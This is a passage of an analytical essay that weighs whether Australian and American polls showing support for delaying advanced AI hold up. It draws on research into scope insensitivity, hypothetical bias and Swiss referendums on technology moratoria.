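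### Which findings hold up

In all of these American polls, only a minority want AI to continue at its present pace or go faster. They made up 35% in the AP-NORC poll, 31% in Politico's and 23% in the Axios Harris poll, though the questions were very different. Even in the choice experiment, respondents chose innovation over safety only about 40% of the time. Few people want AI to speed up. In 2023, 8% wanted it to, and in 2026, 8% called the pace too slow. Wording, order and sponsors can explain the size of a majority for caution, but they probably don't explain why every poll found one.

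Support for any particular measure is much less certain. Among the same voters, support for a temporary ban was 63% or 21%, depending on the alternative offered. In the United States, a majority supports a pause only if pollsters exclude undecided respondents or the question includes a promise of proof of safety.

Differences between groups also depend on the question. The AI Policy Institute calls partisan differences negligible. Democrats and Republicans were only a point apart on waiting until companies can control smarter-than-human AI, but they were 22 points apart on whether AI is developing too fast. Age differences also vary between polls. The institute found that concern rose from 41% among voters under 35 to 73% among those aged 65 and over, while AP-NORC found people under 30 more worried about the pace of AI than people over 60.

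The same doubts apply to SARA's finding that 80% support a ten-year delay. The finding agrees in direction with the other polls, but as Noetel describes the question, respondents couldn't choose strict safety rules without a delay. Given that option, many might have preferred it, as American voters did when the alternative was a ban.

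## Whether answers respond to the numbers in the question

When the AI Policy Institute changed the alternative to a ban, support for the ban moved by 42 points. If respondents weigh the numbers in a question, changing those numbers should change their answers too. Of SARA's respondents, 80% said yes to a ten-year delay that would cut the risk of catastrophe from 5% to 0.5%. If the same delay had cut the risk from 0.5% to 0.05%, the reduction would have been a tenth as large, and some of that 80% should have said no. If just as many had still said yes, the result would show that people like safety, but not how much of it they think is worth ten years.

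Researchers have two ways to test whether answers respond to the numbers in the question. In an internal test, the same person answers the question more than once, with different numbers. In an external test, randomly assigned groups each see one version, and the researchers compare the groups' answers. Internal tests are easier to pass, because a person who remembers her first answer can adjust later ones to look consistent. For example, the Chinese respondents who judged eight death rates for cars accepted the lower rates more readily, but each of them saw all eight.

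### Two thousand birds or two hundred thousand

*Measuring Nonuse Damages Using Contingent Valuation* (Desvousges, Johnson and colleagues, 1992) reports the best-known external test, which was about birds that die in waste oil. Exxon paid for this research into whether contingent valuation was accurate after its tanker, the Exxon Valdez, spilled about 11 million gallons of crude oil off Alaska in 1989. The company expected the authorities to claim damages on behalf of Americans who would never visit that coast but still cared about it. No market puts a price on that kind of loss, so the claim would rest on contingent valuation.

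In May and June 1991, recruiters approached shoppers in two malls in Georgia, and 1,205 adults completed a questionnaire on birds. It described migratory waterfowl that land in ponds of waste oil and die, and a plan to cover the ponds with wire nets, which people would pay for through higher prices. Depending on the version, the nets would save 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 birds a year. Respondents wrote down the most their household would pay. The averages were $80, $78 and $88 respectively, so the average was 10% higher for a hundred times as many birds.

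Scope insensitivity means that answers barely change when the size of the good or harm changes a great deal. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman suggested that when people are asked how much they would pay to save birds from oil, they picture one exhausted bird with oil on its feathers, however many birds there are, and name a sum that matches how the picture makes them feel.

Critics of the study have a good point about its wording. The questionnaires also described the birds as a share of the population: "much less than 1%" for 2,000, "less than 1%" for 20,000, and "about 2%" for 200,000. A respondent who cared about whether the species was in danger could reasonably have seen little difference. Economic theory also predicts only that people who care about the additional birds will pay something more for them, not that payments will rise in proportion to the number of birds.

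Other complaints are weaker. Shoppers completed the survey in 10 to 12 minutes, and Desvousges and colleagues excluded 29% of the answers, mostly from people who gave no figure or who wrote zero as a protest. But they report that other ways of excluding answers made no substantive difference. Because each shopper received a version at random, the survey can show whether the number of birds mattered, even though a sample of shoppers can't show what Americans would pay. Exxon's interest in the result is a fair reason for suspicion, though Desvousges later wrote that he had expected the survey to pass. In a companion experiment, his team compared a plan to prevent small oil spills with a plan to prevent all spills and got similar results.

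Whether the bird study is typical matters more than its flaws. In *Contingent Valuation Surveys*, Richard Carson, an economist who worked on the opposing side, counts more than 30 tests with independent samples and rejects the claim that almost all the evidence came from Exxon and Kahneman. Carson also had a stake, because a general finding of insensitivity would have undermined the national survey that he and his colleagues carried out to value the harm from the Exxon Valdez spill, described in *Contingent Valuation and Lost Passive Use* (Carson, Mitchell and colleagues, 2003).

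Kevin Boyle, one of the bird study's researchers, wrote in a foreword to the 2010 edition that external tests are stricter than ordinary life. A shopper sees both the large box and the small box before deciding what each is worth, while a respondent in an external test sees only one size. He cites work in which choice experiments, where people compare several levels, were more sensitive to scope than contingent valuation. The difference may arise because comparison helps people work out what they want, or because it shows them which feature the researcher expects them to notice.

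### Paying for a smaller chance of death

Theory makes a more precise prediction about small risks of death than about birds. Suppose a woman would pay at most $50 to lower her chance of dying this year by 1 in 100,000. After paying, she is only $50 poorer and almost as likely to die as before, so a second cut of the same size should be worth nearly $50 to her. Ten such cuts lower her chance of dying by 1 in 10,000, so she should be willing to pay nearly $500 for all ten.

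The same argument can be written as an equation. Let u(w) be how well off she is if she lives with wealth w, let death count as zero, and let p be her chance of dying. The most she would pay, v, for a cut of size Δ makes her equally well off with and without it:

(1 − p) × u(w) = (1 − p + Δ) × u(w − v)

When v is small compared with her wealth, this gives approximately

v ≈ Δ × u(w) ÷ [(1 − p) × u′(w)]

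where u′(w) is what one more dollar is worth to her. Everything after Δ stays nearly the same whatever the size of the cut, so v rises in proportion to Δ. Economists call that constant the value of a statistical life. In this example it is $50 ÷ (1/100,000), or $5 million.

The prediction holds only while the payments are small. At $5 million per statistical life, cutting the risk of death by 4.5 percentage points would be worth $225,000, more than most people could pay. Someone who paid less than that for a cut the size of SARA's might lack the money to pay more.

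James Hammitt and John Graham tested the prediction for small health risks in *Willingness to Pay for Health Protection* (1999). Most of the existing surveys they reviewed couldn't show whether people responded properly to the size of a risk. They repeated a recent survey whose results had looked plausible and found that the answers were seriously insensitive to the size of the risk. They also ran their own telephone surveys, with both internal and external tests. The amounts people said they would pay generally rose much less than in proportion to the cut in risk.

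A Canadian survey shows how large the shortfall can be. Krupnick (2001), in *How Much Will People Pay for Longevity*, reports values of a statistical life from about C$1.2 million to C$3.8 million, depending on the size of the cut. If people had paid in proportion, there would have been one value. Respondents considered cuts of 1 in 1,000 and 5 in 1,000 in their chance of dying over ten years, and said what they would pay each year. Spread over the decade, the cuts are 1 in 10,000 and 5 in 10,000 a year, so the payments were roughly

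C$3.8 million × 1/10,000 = C$380

C$1.2 million × 5/10,000 = C$600

Respondents were willing to pay about 1.6 times as much for a reduction in the risk of death that was five times as large. A government that asked only about the smaller reduction would therefore have valued a life at more than three times as much as one that asked only about the larger. *The Willingness To Pay for Mortality Risk Reductions* (Alberini, Krupnick and colleagues, 2001) compared Canadian and American surveys and also found that people would pay more for larger reductions, so respondents in these studies did take the numbers into account.

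### Showing people what the number means

Many people have no feel for the difference between 1 in 10,000 and 5 in 10,000, and a picture may help. Corso, Hammitt and Graham (2001), in *Valuing Mortality-Risk Reduction*, tested this by giving groups different visual aids. One group saw a linear scale, which gives equal space to equal differences in risk. Another saw a logarithmic scale, which gives equal space to each tenfold difference. A third saw an array of 25,000 dots, on which a single dot would represent a risk of 1 in 25,000.

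| What respondents saw | Did they pay more for a larger cut? | Was the increase consistent with proportionality? |
|---|---|---|
| No visual aid | No | No |
| Linear scale | Yes | No |
| Logarithmic scale | Yes | Yes |
| 25,000 dots | Yes | Yes |

These results are the best evidence that the problem is partly how researchers present small probabilities. If people had no preferences about risk, or cared only about supporting a good cause, the dots shouldn't have helped. But "consistent with proportionality" means only that Corso and colleagues couldn't rule proportionality out, which is more likely to happen when a group is small and its answers vary widely. Pictures also don't always work, since the Canadian respondents had seen their risks as coloured squares on a grid of 1,000 and their answers still fell far short of proportionality.

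The way a probability is expressed can also change how large a risk seems. Slovic, Monahan and MacGregor (2000) asked American forensic clinicians whether to discharge a psychiatric patient. When told that 20 out of every 100 similar patients would commit a violent act, 41% refused to discharge the patient, compared with 21% when told that similar patients had a 20% chance of doing so. The researchers thought that "20 out of 100" made clinicians imagine actual violent patients, while "20%" seemed abstract.

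Replacing SARA's "5%" with "1 in 20" could have a similar effect, making respondents think of one world in twenty that ends in disaster. It could also confuse them, because "1 in 200" is a smaller risk than "1 in 20" but contains a larger number. People often focus on the count and neglect the total. In a 1997 experiment by Kimihiko Yamagishi, students rated a cancer that kills 1,286 people out of 10,000 as riskier than one that kills 24.14 out of 100, although the second is nearly twice as deadly. Writing SARA's figures as "500 in 10,000" and "50 in 10,000" would avoid this problem by keeping the denominator fixed.

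### When the harm is frightening

Rottenstreich and Hsee (2001) found that fear can make probability matter less. They asked some students what they would pay to avoid a chance of losing $20, and others what they would pay to avoid a chance of a painful but harmless electric shock. These were the median answers.

| Harm | Payment to avoid a 1% chance | Payment to avoid a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
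| Losing $20 | $1 | $18 |
| Electric shock | $7 | $10 |

When money was at stake, the amount students would pay rose almost in proportion to the probability of losing it. But they paid a lot to avoid even a slight chance of the shock, and only a little more to avoid a near-certain one. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls this probability neglect and argues that it leads governments to overreact to vivid but improbable dangers such as terrorism.

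An AI catastrophe is more frightening than an electric shock, so people who refused SARA's 1% risk may have reacted to the catastrophe and given little thought to the percentage. However, complete neglect of the percentages doesn't explain the answers on delay. If 0.5% were as alarming as 5%, waiting ten years for the lower risk would be pointless, yet four fifths of respondents favoured waiting. Both figures appeared in the same question, so respondents could at least see that one was lower. Some may have noticed that the delay made AI safer without considering how much safer.

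Giving the same answer at different levels of risk is not always a mistake, because someone who refuses any chance of a catastrophe on principle would reject both a 1% and a 0.01% chance.

### Paying for safety and accepting danger

People also put a higher price on something when they are giving it up than when they are getting it. Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler (1990) gave coffee mugs to half of a group of students. The typical owner wanted about $7 to sell a mug, while the typical student without one would pay about $3. Horowitz and McConnell (2002) reviewed 45 studies and found that people demanded, on average, about seven times as much to give something up as they would pay to get it. The gap is usually wider for health and the environment than for ordinary goods.

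Limited incomes explain part of the gap, and another part may arise because no amount of money can make up for losing something irreplaceable. Neither reason explains the gap for the mugs, which were cheap and easy to replace. The usual explanation for that gap is loss aversion, which means that people mind losing a thing more than they enjoy gaining it.

SARA covered both directions of this trade. In the question about delay, respondents started with a 5% risk and could give up ten years to reduce it. In the other, they started with no stated risk and could take on a 1% risk in return for a stable climate and 20 more years of life. A person who simply dislikes giving things up could refuse both the 1% risk and a ten-year wait for a 4.5-point cut in risk. She would look very cautious about risk in the first answer and careless about it in the second.

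Researchers could check how much the starting point matters by reversing the question about delay. Half the sample would read it as Noetel describes it. The other half would read that AI is due in ten years with a 0.5% risk of catastrophe, and that developers could deliver it now if people accepted a 5% risk. Both versions offer the same two outcomes, so if 80% would wait in the original, about 80% should refuse to speed up in the reversed one. Loss aversion suggests that even more would refuse, because the developers would now seem to be adding the extra risk.

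### Do such surveys measure anything?

After the Exxon Valdez spill, the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) had to decide whether contingent valuation belonged in court. It appointed a panel led by the Nobel-winning economists Kenneth Arrow and Robert Solow. The panel reported in 1993 that a careful survey could produce an estimate reliable enough for a judge to start from. It recommended in-person interviews, a yes-or-no vote on a stated price, questions about willingness to pay rather than willingness to accept, and reminders that money spent on one thing isn't available for another. It also put the burden on researchers to prove that answers responded adequately to the size of the damage. The bird study was one of the few studies its report mentioned.

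NOAA and some members of the panel soon disagreed about what "adequately" meant. NOAA proposed rules under which a survey would pass if researchers could detect any difference statistically. Arrow, Solow and two other panel members objected that they had meant a difference of plausible size. With a large enough sample, the extra $8 for 198,000 more birds could have passed NOAA's test.

The economists Peter Diamond and Jerry Hausman went further in *Contingent Valuation: Is Some Number Better than No Number?* (1994). They argued that respondents' dollar answers reflect the enjoyment of supporting a good cause, or an opinion on what the government should do, rather than a preference for the particular good. They proposed a stricter check, the adding-up test, which requires that what people would pay for one improvement, plus what they would pay for a second once they had the first, equal what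 they would pay for both together. Someone who mainly wants to support a good cause might offer $50 in each of the three cases, which fails the test because the two separate payments add up to $100.

Hausman returned to the subject in 2012 in a paper subtitled *From Dubious to Hopeless*. He gave three reasons for his verdict: insensitivity to scope; the gap between what people would pay for something and what they would accept to give it up; and hypothetical bias, the difference between what people say they would choose and what they choose when the choice is real. He thought governments would do better to rely on experts and elected representatives than on survey values.

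Carson replied in the same journal that answers to well-designed surveys usually do respond to scope, and that critics judge the method by its worst examples. He also thought that refusing to estimate a value does harm, because officials tend to count a loss with no number as zero when they add up costs and benefits. That is a strong argument for trying to measure such values, but it doesn't make any particular estimate more accurate, and Hausman can answer that a wrong number may be worse than zero.

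Researchers also disagree about the results of the adding-up test. Desvousges, Mathews and Train applied it in 2015 to a survey about rivers and lakes and found that the amounts people would pay for each improvement separately added up to about three times what they would pay for all of them together. Whitehead (2024) concedes a mistake in his earlier criticism of their work but says that correcting it leaves his conclusions unchanged. He says that eleven other choices they call mistakes are mostly standard practice.

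Many researchers have meanwhile tried to improve the surveys. In *Contemporary Guidance for Stated Preference Studies* (2017), Johnston and colleagues, including Boyle from the bird study, make 23 recommendations for contingent valuation and choice experiments. They say the choice between asking about payment and asking about compensation should depend on the circumstances of each study. They also recommend testing questionnaires on small groups first and convincing respondents that their answers could affect what happens. They treat sensitivity to scope as one of several checks on validity.

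Not all of this dispute applies to AI. A court needed a dollar figure from the Alaskan survey, and an error of a factor of ten could have cost Exxon billions. Voters can firmly believe that AI should go more slowly without having a set number of years they would wait for each percentage point of reduced risk. If SARA's answers turned out to be insensitive to the numbers, it could still be true that most Australians prefer safety to speed, but the survey would not support the claim that they would wait ten years for a cut *of that size*.

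### How to test the ten-year delay

Noetel reports support for ten-year and fifty-year delays but for only one cut in risk, so we can't tell from his figures whether the size of the cut affected support. Researchers could test this with a split sample, offering everyone the same ten-year delay but assigning the risk figures at random.

| Risk without and with the delay | Cut in percentage points | Cut as a share of the risk | Expected lives saved if a catastrophe kills everyone |
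|---|---|---|---|
| 5% to 0.5% | 4.5 | 90% | 360 million |
| 0.5% to 0.05% | 0.45 | 90% | 36 million |
| 5% to 4.5% | 0.5 | 10% | 40 million |

The last row is included because many people confuse absolute and relative changes. If support were equally high for "5% to 0.5%" and "0.5% to 0.05%", respondents might be ignoring the figures, or they might be responding to the 90% reduction in both. Much lower support for "5% to 4.5%" would suggest they were responding to the relative reduction. Similar support for all three would suggest they wanted AI to be safer but paid no attention to how much. If they weighed percentage points, support would be high for "5% to 0.5%" and about equally lower for the other two.

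A ten-year delay that removes 4.5 points of risk means waiting about 2.2 years per point, while one that removes 0.45 points means waiting about 22. If each point of risk and each year of delay always counts the same, a person should support a ten-year delay for the smaller cut only if they would support a hundred-year delay for the larger one. Suppose also that 55% of Australians backed the fifty-year delay for the larger cut, and that the number of years people would wait per point follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. Support for a ten-year delay should then fall from 80% for the larger cut to about 43% for the smaller one.

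That prediction is rough, partly because a hundred-year wait may not seem ten times as bad as a ten-year wait to someone who won't live to see the end of either. But it shows that support for the smaller cut needn't fall sharply. A public willing to wait a very long time for safety could weigh the numbers and still give all three versions fairly high support. Researchers should therefore also vary the delay, perhaps between two, ten and fifty years, so that some offers are bad enough for cautious people to refuse.

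The test wouldn't need an unusually large survey. Dividing a sample as large as SARA's equally among the three cuts, at a single length of delay, would put 311 people in each group, enough to detect a difference of about ten points reliably. Varying the delay too would take more people, or several questions for each person. Everyone should read how many deaths count as a catastrophe and see the risks on the same grid of 10,000 squares, with 500 shaded for 5%, 50 for 0.5% and five for 0.05%. Researchers should ask afterwards whether respondents believed the figures, because people who substitute their own estimates may give the same answer to every version.

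The question about longer lives and a stable climate needs to be tested the same way, with the risk set at random to 10%, 1%, 0.1% or 0.01%. If about half refused at every level, 1% would not be the typical Australian's limit, and a survey that asked about 0.01% could have reported that as the limit instead. If refusals fell steadily as the risk fell, the level at which half accepted would be a real estimate of the public's maximum acceptable risk.

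## Whether answers last and match what people do

Someone can weigh every number in a survey question and still give an answer she wouldn't act on, because the answer has no consequences for her. Hausman criticized contingent valuation for this problem, which is called hypothetical bias. She may also change her mind later. Both possibilities matter for SARA, because real voters would have to support a ten-year delay and keep supporting it for all ten years.

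### How much people overstate what they would pay

Researchers usually measure hypothetical bias by asking people what they would pay for something, then selling it for real money to them or to a similar group. If people say they would pay $20 on average but actually pay $10, the ratio of stated to actual payment is two.

List and Gallet (2001), in *What Experimental Protocol Influence Disparities Between Actual and Hypothetical Stated Values?*, combined 29 experiments and found that people overstated their preferences about threefold on average. Murphy, Allen and colleagues, in *A Meta-Analysis of Hypothetical Bias in Stated Preference Valuation*, found a smaller typical gap by including only studies that used the same method for the hypothetical and the real offer. Across 83 comparisons from 28 studies, the mean ratio of hypothetical to real values was 2.60, but the median was only 1.35,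 because a few extreme results, including one ratio of 25, pulled up the mean. In their statistical model, hypothetical answers of about $10 were accurate, while answers of $32.50 were about twice the real payment. Some of that pattern is automatic, since exaggerating makes an answer larger.

The largest of these reviews, *Understanding Hypothetical Bias* (Penn and Hu, 2018), covers 131 studies. Overall, people said they would pay almost twice what they were actually willing to pay, according to Ohio State University's account of the work, *In surveys, people say they'll pay twice what they're actually willing to* (Crane, 2018).

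Nobody can buy a delay in AI, so there is no such ratio for years of waiting. For a rough estimate, suppose people overstate how long they would wait by the same factors as they overstate how much they would pay. Suppose also, as before, that 55% of Australians backed the fifty-year delay and that willingness to wait follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. Real support for SARA's ten-year delay would then be as follows.

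| People overstate the years they would wait by a factor of | Real support for a ten-year delay |
|---|---|
| 1 (no bias) | 80% |
| 1.35 | 76% |
| 2 | 70% |
| 3 | 64% |

Even if people exaggerated threefold, a majority would still support waiting, because on these assumptions most supporters would wait far longer than ten years. But the calculation is worthless if people said yes to fifty years without thinking about the number.

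SARA's other trade, a 1% risk of catastrophe in return for longer lives and a stable climate, measured what people would accept rather than what they would pay. Penn and Hu (2021), in *The Extent of Hypothetical Bias in Willingness to Accept*, found that most studies of this kind showed less hypothetical bias or none. In their own field experiment, people demanded about as much for a container of honey in a hypothetical sale as in a real one. Selling honey is very different from accepting a risk of catastrophe, but the result gives no reason to assume that people who refused the 1% risk were exaggerating their caution.

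### When people think their answers count

A respondent has more reason to be truthful if she believes the government will use the results. Suppose a town asks residents whether they would support a new park that costs each household $50 a year. If nobody will act on the survey, a resident can say yes and feel generous without paying anything. If the town might build the park, her yes makes both the park and the bill more likely, so she should say yes only if the park is worth more than $50 a year to her.

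Economists call a survey consequential when its answers could affect what happens. In *Consequentiality and Contingent Values*, Poe and Vossler (2012) describe this idea as a new paradigm for understanding hypothetical bias, the gap between stated and real payments. Crane reports that stressing the importance of honest answers reduced this gap by 95%, warning people that respondents tend to exaggerate reduced it by 41%, and asking people how certain they were of their answers reduced it by 99%. These figures come from comparing many studies that also differed in other ways, so adding one of these steps to a new survey may not bring the same improvement.

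The argument that respondents will answer honestly also assumes that they expect to give something up. SARA's respondents may have thought they would lose nothing from a delay. If so, even those who believed the government was listening had little reason to say no.

### Surveys compared with votes

Because a delay in AI would apply to everyone, the best test of a survey about it is whether it predicts how people vote.

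*Is hypothetical bias universal?* (Johnston, 2006) compared survey answers with votes in a later binding referendum on the same local service. Johnston ran the survey before anyone had scheduled or announced the referendum, gave respondents the same information voters later had, and reached a large share of the community. *Validating Hypothetical Surveys Using Binding Public Referenda* (Johnston and Joglekar, 2005), the conference version of the study, reported no evidence of hypothetical bias.

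Surveys can even understate support. Vossler and Watson (2013), in *Understanding the consequences of consequentiality*, surveyed people about a conservation programme that would add a surcharge to local property tax. A real referendum on it was approaching, though most respondents didn't know. Fewer people said yes in the survey than in the referendum, but the difference disappeared among respondents who thought their answers could affect policy. The direction of the bias also varies between countries. Ehmke, Lusk and List, in *Is Hypothetical Bias a Universal Phenomenon?*, compared real and hypothetical votes in China, France, Niger and two American states, and found that people in Niger understated what they would pay.

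Undecided respondents can matter more than exaggeration. In *Externally validating contingent valuation* (2003), Vossler, Kerkvliet and colleagues found that a survey in Corvallis, Oregon, about money for open space closely matched the referendum result only if they counted "undecided" as "no". If undecided Americans voted "no" in a referendum on pausing AI, the 48% who chose a pause in Politico's poll would narrowly lose.

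These were votes on local measures with a known price, which makes them easier to predict than a vote on AI. *Validating vignette and conjoint survey experiments against real-world behavior* (Hainmueller, Hangartner and Yamamoto, 2015) compared survey answers with real votes on a more divisive subject. Until 2003, some Swiss municipalities let residents vote by secret ballot on whether individual immigrants should become citizens. Voters received a leaflet that described each applicant's sex, age, origin, education, language skills, years in Switzerland and integration. In 2014 the researchers recruited 1,979 citizens from the same municipalities, showed them imaginary applicants described by the same characteristics, and asked whom they would accept.

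In the real votes, applicants from Turkey and the former Yugoslavia were about 15 to 19 percentage points more likely to be rejected than similar applicants from the Netherlands. The survey results matched the real ones well, even though respondents might have hidden such a preference from researchers and more than ten years had passed since the votes. The best design showed two applicants side by side in a table, and its estimates were within two percentage points of the real effects on average. It was more accurate than the single written description, even though that was closer to what voters had read.

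This is good evidence for using choice experiments to measure how people weigh a percentage point of risk against a year of delay. It is weaker evidence for a figure like SARA's 80%. Hainmueller and colleagues tested how much each feature changed the chance of rejection, and a survey could measure those effects accurately while overstating how many applicants the public would accept. Yamamoto also told MIT News that real decisions have components that surveys lack. A referendum on AI, for example, would include a campaign in which companies and governments argued about the downsides of a delay.

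### Two Swiss votes for delay

Swiss voters have twice chosen to delay a technology. Any citizen can force a national vote on a change to the constitution by collecting enough signatures, and voters reject about nine in ten of these proposals.

In September 1990, four years after the Chernobyl disaster, Swiss voters approved a ten-year moratorium on new nuclear plants. On the same day they rejected a proposal to phase out nuclear power. In November 2005 they approved a five-year moratorium on growing genetically modified crops commercially.

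| Vote | Proposal | Voted yes |
|---|---|---|
| 1990 | Ten-year moratorium on new nuclear plants | 54.5% |
| 1990 | Phase out nuclear power | 47.1% |
| 2003 | Extend the nuclear moratorium by ten years | 41.6% |
| 2003 | Phase out nuclear power | 33.7% |
| 2005 | Five-year moratorium on genetically modified crops | 55.7% |
| 2016 | Limit the working life of existing reactors | 45.8% |
| 2017 | Energy law that included a ban on new nuclear plants | 58.2% |

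The 1990 result shows that people will actually vote for a ten-year delay, and that some who want a pause don't want a ban. But about 55% is a much smaller majority than SARA's 80%, and only around four in ten eligible voters took part. Voters also gave up little by approving the delays. Switzerland kept its five existing reactors running, and Swiss farmers weren't growing genetically modified crops commercially in 2005. Voters might also feel they were giving up little if a delay stopped more powerful AI but left them today's chatbots. They would not feel that way about a delay that visibly held back a cancer treatment.

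The nuclear moratorium expired, and in 2003 voters refused to renew it. After the 2011 Fukushima disaster the government decided against replacing the old reactors, and in 2017 voters approved a law that banned new ones. In 2025 the government proposed lifting that ban. But parliament has repeatedly extended the moratorium on genetically modified crops, most recently to the end of 2030, so a five-year pause will have lasted 25 years. The extensions continued even after a national research programme reported in 2012 that it had found no harm to health or the environment from such plants.

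The crop moratorium supports Bostrom's worry that a temporary pause on AI could become permanent. The nuclear moratorium is a counterexample, since voters let it end on schedule. Neither proposal specified what the public would need to learn before the delay could end. Similarly, SARA's question assumed a risk of 0.5% after ten years without specifying what should happen if researchers missed that target.

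### Using AI while wanting it slowed

A sceptic might say that people's behaviour contradicts their answers, since many who want AI to slow down use it every day. Safe AI Campaign's *Australian attitudes towards AI regulation* (2026), a survey of 2,010 adults in January 2026, found that 58% used AI for work or personal purposes, and that 41% of those users did so at least once a day.

| | AI users | People who don't use AI |
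|---|---|---|
| AI is moving too fast | 52% | 80% |
| The pace is about right | 42% | 11% |

Users were less worried, but because there were more of them, they made up almost half of all the people who said AI was moving too fast:

(0.58 × 52) ÷ (0.58 × 52 + 0.42 × 80) ≈ 47%

Their position is consistent if giving up AI alone would barely affect the danger. Suppose a chatbot's help is worth $200 a year to a woman who thinks a worldwide slowdown would cut her risk of dying in a catastrophe by 1 in 1,000. At the rate used earlier, $5 million per statistical life, the slowdown is worth $5,000 to her, so she should vote for it even if she would lose the chatbot. But if a billion people use AI and each contributes equally to the danger, quitting by herself would give her only five millionths of a dollar's worth of safety, and she would lose $200 worth of help. Drivers who support a petrol tax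 but keep driving are in the same position.

She may not need to give up the chatbot, since most proposals for a pause would leave existing systems in place. Her use of AI is therefore weak evidence of whether she would support a delay, just as passengers who keep flying after a crash may still want stricter inspections. It does show that she would lose something if a slowdown made her tools worse or more expensive.

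Using AI might also make people less worried, as riding in driverless cars seems to. The Australian survey can't separate this effect from less worried people being more likely to start using AI. Younger people were also more likely to use AI (77% of those under 30, compared with 27% of those aged 60 and over).

### Whether opinions last

The most detailed record of American opinion on AI is *Support for AI Development* (Jones, 2026), by the sociologist Jason Jones (not the economist who wrote *The A.I. Dilemma*). Since April 2024, a program has asked 11 people a day how far they agree with the statement "I support further development of artificial intelligence". By the end of May 2026, 8,551 people had answered on a scale from −3 to +3.

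Average support fell from 0.99 in the first 30 days to 0.46 in the last 30. It appears to have risen slowly until about April 2025 and then fallen, although Jones calls the turning point speculative. The fall was real but modest, and respondents still leaned towards further development. A person can support further development and still want it to go more slowly, so this result is consistent with polls in which most Americans call the pace too fast. Pew's measure of concern barely moved over the same period, perhaps because it has only three answers. Someone who was already "more concerned than excited" can become much more worried without changing her answer.

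The answers reflected more than passing moods, since people who said they were more willing to take risks in life also supported AI more. Support differed by about two points between the two ends of the risk scale, almost four times the fall in average support. Republicans have also supported AI development more than Democrats since December 2024, the month after they won the presidency and both houses of Congress. Jones suggests that people may support a powerful technology more when their own party is in charge. If he is right, an election could change support for a delay even if the danger stayed the same, and ten years in Australia would include at least three federal elections.

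In the Australian survey, opinions about AI barely changed between August 2025 and January 2026, but views on policy shifted. The share who thought AI was moving too fast went from 64% to 63%, and the share who thought its risks outweighed its benefits stayed at 46%. Support for strict rules, "even if it slows innovation", rose from 28% to 36%, while support for a balance between protection and innovation fell from 61% to 53%. The campaign group that commissioned the survey wants stronger regulation, but it published both sets of results.

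SARA offers little evidence on whether opinions last, because the headline results of its two rounds come from different questions. In 2024 about nine in ten respondents wanted a national regulator for AI, and in 2025 nine in ten said that measures such as testing and audits would make them trust AI more. Both results suggest support for oversight, but they can't show whether opinion changed. The ten-year delay appears only in the 2025 results.

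A second survey with a new sample would show whether total support had lasted, but not whether individuals had stuck to their answers. Suppose 80% say yes in both years. If everyone has a settled view, the same 80% say yes each time. If each person answers at random with an 80% chance of saying yes, only

0.8 × 0.8 = 64%

say yes twice, even though the totals are identical. To tell these cases apart, researchers would have to ask the same people again a few months later.

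### What information changes

A deliberative poll tests whether people keep their opinions after a serious discussion. Organisers invite a random sample of the public, give them balanced briefing materials, let them question experts and talk in small groups, and ask them the same questions before and after. In 2023 Meta and Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab ran one on chatbots with about 1,500 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. Participants discussed how chatbots should advise people and how human they should seem, but not whether AI development should slow down.

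Deliberation could raise or lower support for a delay. Participants would hear that patients might die while waiting and that rivals might not delay, but also why some researchers think the danger is much greater than 5%.

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) measured the effect of a much shorter discussion, held at Harvard in March 2026. Nate Soares, who co-wrote both the study and the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then put counterarguments to him for about 35 minutes before taking questions from the audience. Of the roughly 180 people who came, 89 completed matching surveys before and after the event.

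Respondents estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction or permanent disempowerment if companies carried on largely unimpeded. The median rose from 50% to 70%, but respondents chose from seven bands, so the median could move only in big steps. The mean rose less, from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 54 of the 89 people didn't change their answer.

People who knew little about the subject changed their estimates most. Of the 15 who had heard "a little" about it, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the ten self-described experts, none raised their estimates and two lowered them. So an estimate from someone new to the subject may depend heavily on who they have just heard. Most of SARA's respondents were probably closer to the newcomers than to the experts.

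The event can't show what the wider public would think after hearing the same arguments. A talk with that title attracts people who already take the danger seriously, and 93% of the matched participants agreed beforehand that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with 70% of American voters in a 2023 poll. There was also no comparison group. Kestin and Soares acknowledge that participants selected themselves and that some may have felt pressure to agree with the speaker. They measured opinions immediately after the talk, so the change might have faded within a week.

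### How much AI matters to voters

A person can sincerely support a ten-year delay without letting it affect her vote. When Safe AI Campaign asked Australians to rate the importance of ten issues, most of them about technology, AI came eighth. It was important to 68%, while digital privacy was important to 87% and the future of employment to 83%. This ranking probably understates how much AI matters, because several of the higher-ranked issues, such as jobs and misinformation, are partly about AI.

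The result for catastrophe is less encouraging for supporters of a delay. When Australians were asked to name AI's biggest risk in their own words, 22% mentioned jobs and 10% mentioned losing control of AI. By contrast, SARA's 2024 respondents most often chose "preventing dangerous and catastrophic outcomes" from a list of priorities for government action on AI. But that phrase covers far more than extinction, and respondents didn't have to rank it against issues outside AI, such as hospitals or housing.

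Messages about everyday harms also seem better at moving people to act. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025), 1,063 Americans repeatedly saw four short messages about AI, drawn from 18 on six themes, and picked the most and least compelling. Messages about jobs did best overall, followed by those about children, and those about extinction did worst. The researchers want to mobilise the public to demand regulation, so they had a practical reason to find out which messages work, but they also began with the view that talk of extinction doesn't.

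Each theme had only three messages, so one badly written message could lower the whole theme's result, as happened with mental health. The method also ranks messages against one another, so messages about extinction could come last and still persuade many people. Most importantly, respondents said which messages moved them, but the researchers didn't observe whether anyone signed a petition or contacted a politician. In focus groups, people who worried about losing their jobs to AI rarely saw it as a political matter and often thought it was up to them to retrain.

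All of this evidence predates the AI hacking incidents of July 2026, which may have made AI more important to voters. Even so, public support has less influence where people can't vote on the issue separately. The Swiss could vote on the nuclear moratorium without also choosing a government. Australians have no national citizens' initiative, so those who want a ten-year delay would have to find a party that supports it and care enough about the delay to vote for that party whatever its policies on housing, health and tax.

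## Whether public answers should set the safety standard

Governments don't have to follow public opinion on risk, however sincere and settled it is. Noetel argues that even the lowest expert estimates put AI's dangers far above what the public will tolerate, and that Australia should regulate AI accordingly. Spelled out in full, an argument of this kind runs:

1. People exposed to a risk have a claim to decide how large it may be.
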